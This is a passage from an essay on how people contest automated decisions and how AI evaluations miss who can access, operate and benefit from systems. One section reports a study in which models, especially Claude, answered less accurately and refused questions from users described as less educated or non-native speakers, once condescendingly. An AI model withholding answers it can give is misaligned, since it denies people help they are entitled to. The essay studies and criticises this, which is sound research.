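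News reports often repeat the complaint's claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The patients' lawyers inferred this from the share of refusals that appeals reversed, which is the mistake described above. Their claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal comes from an older KFF study of marketplace plans, where appeals are much rarer than in Medicare Advantage.

Better evidence comes from a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). But naviHealth also brought its own staff and targets, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of the people using it.

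UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests for approval in 2024, the highest share of any large Medicare Advantage insurer. But it required approval for fewer services than most, so it refused about 13 requests per 100 members, almost the same as Elevance, which had the lowest refusal rate.

The court has allowed two contract claims to go ahead because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, but not the source code, the data or the rules it uses. The court has not yet decided whether the tool makes coverage decisions. In August the patients had not yet applied to sue on behalf of other members, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026).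 Lawyers have taken almost three years to get part of an explanation that Lokken needed within days.

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, an automated scheme that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It involved no machine learning. Recipients had reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported.

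Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. She had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the system flagged her as having probably hidden A$500 in each of those fortnights. The department then asked her to prove otherwise and demanded money back if she could not.

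Staff had seldom averaged income before Robodebt. When they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other information to check the result against, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The new scheme was meant to cover more than 850,000 cases, and it left people accused of owing money to check the results themselves.

Contesting an alleged debt could be hard because some dated from 2010–11, and a person might need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. The department treated anyone who could not find them as owing the money, even if every report they had made was accurate.

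Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people did challenge their debts, and that tribunals repeatedly ruled against the use of averaging. But each ruling cancelled or changed only one person's debt. The department did not appeal the rulings to a higher level, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the next person with the same problem could not cite them.

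The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also failed to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully. Nine years later, the Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the office during the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for the cabinet in 2015. The Commission judged that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four others. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

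The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its chief legal adviser told it that parts of the process were unlawful. A year later it settled a class action that involved repaying more than A$720 million on about 430,000 debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. These payments could not repair all of the damage. A public inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

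The mistake was easy to explain, and some people had pointed it out within two years. People won individual cases, but nobody with power over the scheme had to apply the rulings to everyone else. A machine-learning model could be even harder to challenge, because a tribunal cannot check its result with simple arithmetic.

### Banned accounts and dismissed drivers

In July 2025 the BBC reported that Meta had banned three men from Instagram for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored their accounts after the BBC contacted its press office. More than 100 other people told the BBC that the company had wrongly banned them too. Meta uses AI to help find accounts that break its rules, but it did not confirm what had gone wrong in these cases.

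A wrongly banned person may lose customers, messages and years of photographs, and may fear that the police will call. A journalist's email got the three men's accounts restored after appeals inside the app had failed, but few people can get a journalist to write on their behalf. The other complaints show that many people felt stuck, but nobody has independently checked them, so they can't be used to estimate how often Meta's systems are wrong.

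Workers on delivery and taxi apps can lose their income the same way. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to explain how it had decided to dismiss drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers would probably have learned very little without both a union's support and a legal right to an explanation.

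### Chatbots that block the way to a person

A person can have a right to object and still be unable to reach anyone who will listen. Benefits specialists described clients "getting stuck in a loop" on the US Social Security phone line, and this complaint is common. A 2023 report on banks' chatbots by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, described customers in "doom loops" who could not get help or reach a member of staff.

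The regulator was also concerned that a chatbot might not recognise a legal complaint. If a customer writes "I never bought this", US law may require the bank to investigate by a deadline. A chatbot that replies with a link to recent transactions has given correct information, but the bank may never open an investigation.

In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study participant complained that people can't get help from AI customer service unless they know "the right keywords", and called this a kind of discrimination. This is one person's opinion, but it matches the experience of people who have had to repeat "agent" to an automated system to reach a human.

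Companies can reasonably use chatbots to reset passwords and answer questions about opening hours, which gives staff more time for disputes. But if a company measures a bot by how few people it passes on to staff, a customer who gives up counts the same as one who got help. There seems to be no good public estimate of how many people give up with a valid complaint. Companies could produce one by phoning a random sample of customers who left a chat without reaching a member of staff.

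### What the law grants

The best-known right is in Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions if it needs them for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed, but the person can then demand human involvement, give their side and contest the result. Another article requires the company to give them meaningful information about how the system reached its decision. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a company cannot meet this duty just by handing over a formula.

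Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made by automated processing alone, so it leaves many people unprotected. A company can avoid it by having an employee make the final decision, as long as the employee really considers that decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

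In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. People would keep the right to contest such decisions, but companies would probably make more of them. Britain has already loosened its version of the rule for most personal data, but it kept the rights to human involvement and to challenge the result.

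Several newer rules have just started to apply or soon will.

| Rule | What it gives people | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation and human review of an automated credit check | 20 November 2026 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A human decision on suspension or dismissal, with reasons and a review | 2 December 2026 (deadline for national laws) |
| Spain's customer service law | A human agent on request, from large firms and essential services | 28 December 2026 |
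| California privacy regulations | Notice of important automated decisions, information about them, and an opt-out or a human appeal | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's revised AI law | Reasons for a refusal, correction of wrong data, and human review | 1 January 2027 |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act is meant to fill part of the gap in the GDPR. It covers decisions that people make with the help of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the result, but the article doesn't give them a right to have the decision changed.

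The act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for Article 86. But EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone most of the rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027. Probably no one can make much use of Article 86 before then.

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation or a human review of an automated decision. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever software they use, and Medicare Advantage insurers must consider each patient's circumstances rather than rely on an algorithm alone. Since 2025, California has required that a doctor or other qualified clinician, not an AI system, decide whether care is medically necessary. But state insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most insured Americans under 65, according to KFF.

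Rules on reaching a human agent are rarer. Since June 2026, an EU directive has entitled people who buy financial services online to ask for a person when the seller uses a chatbot. A bill in the US Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require call centres to transfer customers to a person on request, but it has not become law.

Most of these rights also depend on someone using them. They do little for people who don't know there was a decision, such as someone who never saw a job advert because an algorithm showed it to others. California's privacy regulations do not bind public agencies, so a benefit claimant there has to rely on older rules about fair hearings.

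### Whether human review corrects mistakes

Many of these laws assume that a human reviewer will catch the error. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 article and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. They often defer to the algorithm, and when they overrule it, they may make the result worse. In the experiment with doctors described earlier, those who had answered correctly switched to the model's wrong answer about a third of the time.

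Reviewers may also have too little time to consider each case. According to Potter, patients suing Cigna, another large US insurer, allege that its doctors used a system called PxDx to refuse claims in batches, at about one per second. If so, the doctors signed the refusals without meaningfully reviewing them.

The high success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals shows that a second review can change many decisions. Appeals probably work partly because someone adds new information. Darlene Buckner had heart surgery in 2023, and UnitedHealth refused to pay for rehabilitation or nursing care afterwards. A hospital case worker appealed for her, and approval for nursing care came the next day, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*. But she had already gone home and needed another referral, so her care started several days late.

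To give a useful review rather than just sign the letter, a reviewer therefore needs the evidence of the person contesting the decision as well as the system's output, enough time to read both, and the freedom to disagree with the system without missing a performance target. It would also help if the reviewer formed an opinion before seeing the system's recommendation.

### Designing systems that people can challenge

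*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares the ways laws let people challenge decisions. Some laws set out a detailed procedure, while others, such as the GDPR, establish a general right and leave companies to work out the procedure. Laws also differ in whether they define what counts as a wrong decision or only guarantee a hearing. A right to contest is weak if the company chooses the procedure and the law gives the reviewer no standard for deciding when the person should win.

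The US has a detailed procedure for credit card disputes. A customer has 60 days to report a billing error in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within 90, and it may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The customer doesn't need to understand the bank's software. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the burden was on individuals to disprove debts that the government had never established.

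In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Kars Alfrink and colleagues review earlier research and recommend that designers build in safeguards, explanations, ways for people to influence a decision, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. They also recommend that developers involve the people affected from the start and keep checking the system once it is in use. The review does not test whether systems built this way make fewer lasting mistakes.

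The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reached similar conclusions from a real failure. It recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them. It also recommended that people be able to phone or visit an office, and that agencies stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows them to continue.

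Its most useful recommendations may be those that do not depend on each person objecting. It asked the benefits agency to find tribunal decisions that raise wider legal problems and bring them to senior officials, and it asked for important first-level decisions to be published. An agency could go further and recheck every similar case after it loses an appeal. If it had wrongly refused 1,000 people for the same reason, one successful appeal could help them all.

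### Appeals by people who write well, and by AI

Appeals tend to favour people who are confident, healthy and good at writing letters, or who know someone who is. One of the UnitedHealth patients, Frank Perry, needed rehabilitation after a severe fall. The company refused to approve it, but eventually agreed after his wife, a doctor, phoned to argue. A man with the same injury and no doctor in the family might have gone home without rehabilitation. If successful appeals mainly help people like Perry, a generous appeals process could make a system more unequal than if it never corrected its mistakes, though fewer people would suffer from them.

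AI can now do much of the writing in an appeal. A patient can upload a refusal letter and the terms of their plan, ask what the insurer's argument is, and have a polished appeal within minutes. Several services do this specifically for health insurance. This could remove a serious obstacle for people who find formal letters difficult, and it costs far less than a lawyer.

Some providers of these services advertise high success rates, but these are hard to interpret because about 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeed anyway. A fair test would offer AI help to a random half of people who had just been refused care, then compare how many in each half got the care. No such trial appears to be public.

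A chatbot can help a patient appeal a decision, but it cannot supply a medical record the patient doesn't have, and it may invent a court case or medical study that makes the appeal less credible. People who already use AI well will probably benefit first. People who don't know that they can challenge a decision will not ask a chatbot for help.

Insurers and agencies would also have to handle many more appeals. If people challenged half of Medicare Advantage refusals, there would be about 2 million appeals a year instead of 470,000. Insurers might hire more reviewers or refuse fewer requests. They might also use AI to reject appeals that patients had used AI to write, with no person reading either side.

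More appeals would be an improvement if they made careless refusals expensive for insurers. But it would be simpler for an insurer to use the same technology before refusing anyone. Software that can write an appeal can also detect that a request lacks a therapist's notes and prompt the hospital to send them, so the patient wouldn't need to appeal.

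## What evaluations of outputs measure and what they miss

Output-focused evaluations score a model's answers to prepared inputs. Such an evaluation could show that a chatbot writes good appeals against denied insurance claims, but not how many patients with denied claims would think to ask a chatbot, describe their case properly and send the appeal.

### The chance that a person benefits

To get the chance that someone benefits from an AI system, multiply five other chances together:

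P(benefit) = P(let in) × P(can operate) × P(adequate request) × P(correct output) × P(answer used well)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. For example, P(can operate) is the share of people with access who can use the interface. Multiplying the probabilities therefore doesn't assume that failures at different steps are independent.

The table gives invented figures for 100 people from each of two groups. People in group A have money, good English and some practice with chatbots, and people in group B have little of any of these.

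| Step | Group A: chance | Group A: people left | Group B: chance | Group B: people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let in | 0.98 | 98 | 0.85 | 85 |
| Can operate | 0.98 | 96 | 0.80 | 68 |
| Adequate request | 0.85 | 82 | 0.50 | 34 |
| Correct output | 0.95 | 78 | 0.95 | 32 |
| Answer used well | 0.80 | 62 | 0.50 | 16 |

An output-focused evaluation estimates only the fourth chance, using requests that testers wrote. Here the model would score equally well for both groups, even though 62% of group A benefit and only 16% of group B do.

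Improving the model's accuracy hardly helps group B. If accuracy rose to 99% for everyone, about 65% of group A and 17% of group B would benefit, and the gap would grow from 46 percentage points to 48. Even a model that never made a mistake would help only 17% of group B. If people in group B made adequate requests as often as people in group A, 27% of them would benefit without any improvement in accuracy.

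Nobody seems to have measured all five chances for the same people. The Oxford medical trial measured the last three, and in that trial the models' knowledge poorly predicted what people learned from them.

The formula treats each step as a pass or a fail, though a half-useful answer can still help. It also doesn't account for people in a chat being able to try again. A chatbot that asks good questions makes an adequate request more likely, so a test that scores single replies misses part of what the model contributes. The formula also leaves out people who never use a system but are subject to its decisions.

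### What varied inputs can catch

Testers can learn more about the fourth chance by changing who seems to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They put a short biography of the user before each question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. For comparison, they also asked every question without a biography.

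GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all got significantly fewer of the misconception questions right when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and Claude's were the clearest. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers got the worst results. Among highly educated users, nationality made no real difference to GPT-4 or Llama 3, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

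Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than anyone else. In one reply, Claude told a user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered the same questions for other people, so it had the knowledge it withheld.

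A standard test asks each question once, without a biography, so it would have missed all of this. But the biographies were partly caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. The result may matter more now that chatbots remember users, because a system can use someone's stored schooling and nationality without being given a biography.

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with 2026 models. In the closest newer study, *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested the effect of less fluent English. They took real writing requests in Chinese from public chat logs and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 models that anyone can download. Another language model, which was given a good translation of the original request, scored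 the replies on a five-point scale.

The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their replies, but prompts with thinner content, poorer organisation or a smaller vocabulary got replies with the same weaknesses. The researchers rated prompts from 1 to 4 on several aspects of fluency, and each extra point on one aspect was associated with replies that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Replies from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

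Zhou and colleagues call the effect substantial. It looks modest for any one aspect, since going from the worst level to the best would add between 0.12 and 0.42 points, but the effects would add up for someone weak in several aspects at once, as people who write poor English probably are. Part of the effect may have little to do with English, because a prompt with vague ideas scores low on content and is hard to answer in any language. The scoring model also agreed only moderately with human judges.

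The study covers only the first reply, so it can't show whether people get a better answer by asking again. It also leaves out the leading commercial chatbots, including Claude, which had the most worrying results in the earlier experiment. Together, the two studies are good evidence that some models have given worse answers to some people, but they don't show how large the problem is in the chatbots most people use today.

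Adding languages to a test can even hide a problem if testers look only at the average. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, measured how strongly models prefer a stereotyped statement to its alternative. In one item, all three models strongly preferred the stereotype that an elderly woman needs help with her smartphone when tested in English, scoring 0.83 to 0.93, where 0.5 is neutral.

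After translation, the model Aya-23 still preferred the stereotype in Chinese (0.88) but preferred the opposite in Spanish (0.32). Their average, 0.60, looks much fairer than the English result, though the model is clearly biased in both Chinese and Spanish. A developer who reported only the average could claim progress that no user would notice.

### People missing from logs and ratings

Developers also study chat logs and users' ratings, which come from real people with real problems. But the logs leave out anyone who couldn't get into the system or couldn't send a message.

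Failures that people don't notice distort the record further. In a hypothetical example, the two groups from the table have 1,000 people each, and the developer counts a conversation as a failure only if the user complains. Users complain about half of the failures in group A and a tenth of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who need help | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People in the logs | 960 | 680 |
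| People who benefit | 620 | 162 |
| People who complain | 170 | 52 |
| Success rate according to the logs | 82% | 92% |
| Share of the whole group who benefit | 62% | 16% |

The developer would conclude that the chatbot serves group B better. These figures are invented too, but a large difference in complaints is realistic. In the WildChat study, the least fluent users showed no sign of noticing most of the failures in their conversations.

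Training can carry the distortion into the next model, because developers commonly train models to produce more of the answers that people rated highly. If the ratings come from users, people who never gained access have no influence on the model, and users reward wrong answers they fail to spot. Paid raters could include people who don't use chatbots, but they can miss mistakes too.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain their results. Raters who know little about a subject probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so training may teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. They also suggest that training may discourage a model from answering when the answer might mislead the user, which could explain Claude's refusals. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers tested neither.

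Researchers who use logs have the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues started from conversations that people had already managed to begin, then dropped prompts that mixed languages, the shortest and longest 5%, and 70% of the remaining prompts with fewer than 30 tokens. This removed prompts from bilingual people who switch languages mid-message, and many from people who type only a few words. The choices were sensible for a controlled test, since it is hard to rate the fluency of five words.

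### Where researchers look for harm

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) divided tests into three layers. The capability layer covers what a system does by itself, such as how often it makes false statements. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, including whether it does its job and for whom it works well. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment, including differences in take-up between countries.

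For a clinic's phone system, a capability evaluation would measure the word error rate. A human interaction evaluation would test whether a patient with slurred speech manages to book an appointment, and a systemic impact evaluation would examine whether such patients get less care once most clinics have switched to these systems.

Researchers at Google DeepMind gathered all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most of these tested the systems' capabilities, and few looked at how people interact with the systems or at systemic impact. Several benchmarks for discrimination covered only binary gender or skin colour, leaving out traits such as disability, age and social class.

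That collection is now dated, and a later review is broader. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found 791 measures of how well AI systems meet ethical principles, in 257 computing articles published up to 2023. Of these measures, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between the user and the output. The shares overlap because some measures assess more than one part.

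About a quarter of the 791 measures (201) concern users, but most of these are about trust or transparency, such as whether people feel they understand how a system reached a decision. Someone can understand a system and still be unable to use it. Only 53 of the 791 measures deal with quality-of-service harm, and only five of those examine the interaction. The others mostly compare a model's accuracy for different groups.

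Rismani and colleagues also found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. A good score may mean less harm to people, but nobody in this literature had checked. The review is a better guide to what academics had proposed by 2023 than to what companies test today.

Incident records describe harms that have happened, so they could in principle include people whom the tests miss. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three public databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016. They studied 1,901 of these in detail to compare each with what the companies involved had told US investors before and after it. Language models labelled each incident using the three layers. About 58% of the harms began with the system's capability, 25% with human interaction and 17% with systemic effects.

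The coding scheme has no category for people who never gained access to a system. The closest of its 24 risk types are unequal performance across groups, unfair distribution of benefits, and increased inequality. "Accessibility and inclusion" appears only in a list of 47 sectors, along with farming and sport. The scheme's examples of harm from human interaction are deception, manipulation, over-reliance and exploitation by a user, all of which require someone who can operate the system.

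The scheme covers unfair decisions better. It treats a wrongful denial as a harm, and one of its risk types covers decisions that nobody can explain or audit. But an incident first has to reach a database, usually through a news report, so the case of a blind customer who gives up because they cannot find the send button is unlikely to be recorded.

The 2020 study of speech recognition by Koenecke and colleagues is one of the 1,901 incidents. The databases date it to 23 March 2020, when the study came out, though the software had presumably been mistranscribing Black speakers for years. The coders listed the Stanford researchers who tested the software as its deployers, and placed the harm in the capability layer. This harm entered the databases because academics measured it, and the thousands of people who had repeated themselves to their phones do not appear as separate incidents.

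Companies' filings fill few of these gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues found that in 44% of capability incidents and 58% of human interaction incidents, companies did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before or after the incident. None of the filings from the five companies in the speech recognition study mentioned unequal performance.

### What developers publish

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on how they tested it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. It scored each report for detail in seven areas, including unequal performance across groups of people. A report gets 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a full account.

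| Developer | Average detail on unequal performance (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Cohere | 2.00 |
| Mistral | 1.36 |
| Google | 1.33 |
| OpenAI | 1.18 |
| Meta | 0.75 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 |
| Z.ai | 0.00 |

These scores measure how much a developer reported, so a company with a low score may still have fair models or have run tests it didn't publish. Even so, the averages for Google and OpenAI are closer to the score for a vague mention than to the score for a concrete result. Cohere scores highest, possibly because it has put a lot of work into multilingual models.

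None of the seven areas covers whether disabled people can operate a product or whether ordinary users get the right answer from it, so a developer could score 3 in every area without ever watching a member of the public use its product. The financial costs area covers the cost of building and running a model, not what users pay. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society because these depend on where and how someone deploys a model. This is reasonable for a bare model that other companies build into their products, but less satisfactory for ChatGPT or Claude, where one company makes both the model and the app.

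Across all seven areas, developers' reports scored an average of 0.77 and independent evaluations 2.64. This comparison is biased against developers, because the researchers found the independent studies by searching for these topics, while a developer's report scores zero on any topic it skips. The search ended in October 2025, so it does not cover the system cards of this year's models.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One, from a commercial company, said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another thought companies focused on toxic answers because these damage their reputation more than unequal performance does. Ten interviews can't establish how the industry thinks, but this explanation fits the scores. A screenshot of an offensive reply can spread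 widely within a day, but someone who gives up on a chatbot has no comparable screenshot to share.

### How testers' skill affects estimates of misuse

The formula also applies to people who want to do harm, with a successful attack in place of a benefit. Before releasing a model, developers often have testers try to get dangerous help from it. If the testers fail, the model may be unable or unwilling to help, or the testers may not have been skilled enough to get it to help. If the testers weren't skilled enough, the test makes the model look safer than it is, because a more skilled criminal could succeed.

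Testing can also overstate a risk, because expert testers may obtain instructions for an attack that most criminals would not know how to ask for and could not carry out. Weidinger and colleagues point out that this kind of testing can measure human interaction if researchers record how much difficulty the testers had. For example, reporting that two specialists needed three weeks to get past a safeguard is more informative than reporting only that they got past it.

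Typical users are the wrong group to study when assessing misuse, because a few very capable people may account for most of the danger. A test with average users could therefore be badly misleading. Researchers do need to study ordinary patients to learn how many people a health chatbot helps.

### Whether this is an alignment problem

In response to this evidence, AI developers could widen their tests by writing each question in several languages and dialects, adding typing mistakes, leaving out important facts, and varying what the model knows about the user. Such tests should be routine, because they are inexpensive, easy to repeat, and would have caught the refusals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. But they measure only how a model answers, not who can get access to it, who can operate the app, or what people do with a correct answer. Testers also have to think of each variation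 in advance, and they may know little about the people they are imitating.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means judging the risks of a technical system within the wider social systems it belongs to. Weidinger and colleagues support this with a lesson from safety engineering that accidents can happen even when each component works, because of how the components and the people interact.

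Many of the harms described so far are of this kind. No faulty component harmed the Social Security caller who gets the correct web address but has no internet at home. However, whole systems are hard to test, as Weidinger and colleagues admit. In the Social Security case, nobody could separate the effect of the phone lines from that of the staff cuts. A developer also can't fix an agency's staffing, so an evaluation of the whole system may leave everyone blaming somebody else.

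A third response is that these harms are real but are not alignment problems. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend, or to act on good values. Most people in the world could not afford a perfectly aligned model that cost $200 a month, and better training would not change its price. On this view, paywalls, broken buttons and appeal rights are questions of distribution, which economists, designers and lawyers understand better than alignment researchers do. Another worry is that a safety team that takes on every harm may have less time for catastrophic ones.

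Part of this dispute is about what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses the simple view that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. Research on the harms of inaccessible chatbots would easily qualify. The paper notes that this view conflicts with the tendency of safety researchers and organisations to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems.

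It seems most sensible to decide separately for each harm whether it is an alignment problem. Prices and country limits concern distribution, and an unlabelled button is an ordinary design fault. But a model that withholds an answer because the user seems uneducated is failing to do what that user wants, and if it learned to do so from training on human ratings, a standard alignment method caused the failure. A model that never asks a patient the question that matters, or an agent that misreads its principal's instructions, is also close to the central concern of alignment research, because working out what someone wants is most of the task.

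The two camps may be closer than their arguments suggest. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from the US government's AI standards centre, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, and several universities. It acknowledges that different priorities have led to conflict in the past, but finds that the groups want many of the same outcomes. Who takes on the work still matters. Before a model is released, alignment researchers at a company can change how it treats a hesitant user, but they rarely set its price or decide whether a benefits office keeps its counter open.

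## Testing the whole path from person to result

A test that can find all of these failures has to involve people and start before they type anything. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), an early attempt to study more than outputs, proposed recording the whole process of working with a model and asking users as well as outside judges about it. But such a test begins once someone is already using the model, so it leaves out people who never get access and people contesting a decision.

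### A test for each step

To test access, a benefits agency can count how many people start an identity check, how many it refuses and how many give up. These counts alone don't show harm, because some of the people who didn't pass were impostors and others passed the next day. So the agency needs to contact a random sample of the people who didn't pass. Suppose 10,000 people start the check and 1,500 don't pass. Staff reach 200 of them and find that 120 are entitled to the benefit and still don't have it. If those 200 are typical, the check has kept out about 900 eligible people. They may not be typical, since impostors avoid such calls and some honest people have no working phone.

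The next step is operating the interface. Checking a page against WCAG can reveal an unlabelled button, but it can't show whether a blind customer is able to dispute a payment. To find out, researchers can ask disabled people to complete the task on their own phones and computers. A page that works with the newest version of a screen reader in a laboratory may fail with one that someone has spent years adjusting. The researchers record whether each person finishes, how long it takes and whether they need help.

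A small trial is usually enough to find common faults. If a fault stops one user in four, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight participants will run into it (1 − 0.75⁸). For a fault that stops one user in 20, the chance is only 34%. Eight people are also too few to estimate a success rate.

Researchers can test whether people can make an adequate request by randomly giving some participants a chatbot and letting the rest use whatever they normally would. The Oxford medical trial needed such a control group to show that chatbots gave people no advantage. A trial about the missing deposit could give participants the lease and the landlord's letters instead of a summary, because a summary would reveal which facts matter.

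A test of whether people can judge a model's answers should include wrong answers as well as right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, someone who believes everything it writes will also be right 95% of the time, even if they can't spot mistakes. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Someone who accepts 80% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones can barely tell them apart. Participants should be free to look things up, as they would at home, and should be told afterwards which answers were wrong.

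To test the last step, the appeal, an agency can put invented cases with known mistakes into its own system and have testers appeal them. The testers would record how many days each appeal took, whether a person read it and whether the agency corrected the mistake. If half of the appeals were polished letters and half were short and misspelled, the agency could also see whether better-written appeals get better results. Outsiders would need the agency's permission, since a false claim may be illegal. They could instead follow volunteers with real cases, although then nobody knows for certain which decisions were wrong.

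### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a city wants to replace its benefits helpline with a chatbot, and needs to know whether people who left school early can use it as well as other residents can. A sample of the chatbot's users would leave out many of those most likely to fail. The city should choose addresses at random, invite people by post and in person, and offer to visit those who can't travel. Each participant would try to find out which documents they need for a claim.

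The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If 50% of one group and 40% of the other succeed, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384.2

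The city needs 385 people in each group, or 770 in total. If only 40% of those it invites agree to take part, it has to invite about 1,930. Detecting a gap of five points would take about four times as many participants.

An AI agent's success rate can differ by about ten percentage points between groups of users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people play customers who needed help from an AI agent with online shopping orders. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke standard English and on 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American English. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task.

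That study had only about 120 people in the first group and 100 in the second, but each person did four tasks. Repeated tasks add information, though less than new people would, because someone who fails once is more likely to fail again. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, 154 people doing four tasks each give about as much information as 385 people doing one.

The city also has to count people who never manage to ask a question. Suppose it recruits 400 early school leavers, of whom 80 cannot log in and 160 succeed, a success rate of 40%. If the analysts drop the 80 as "incomplete", the rate becomes 160 out of 320, or 50%, and the gap between the two groups disappears.

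A trial of 770 people can show that one group does worse with the chatbot, but not that the chatbot is the reason, since that group may have done worse with the old phone helpline too. To find out, the city would randomly assign half of each group to the helpline. Detecting whether the chatbot helps one group ten points more than the other would then take about 3,100 people. Few cities could do this for every group that matters. For small groups, such as people who are both deaf and blind, using a task trial to find and fix faults is more useful than estimating the gap.

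### Recent proposals for testing interactions

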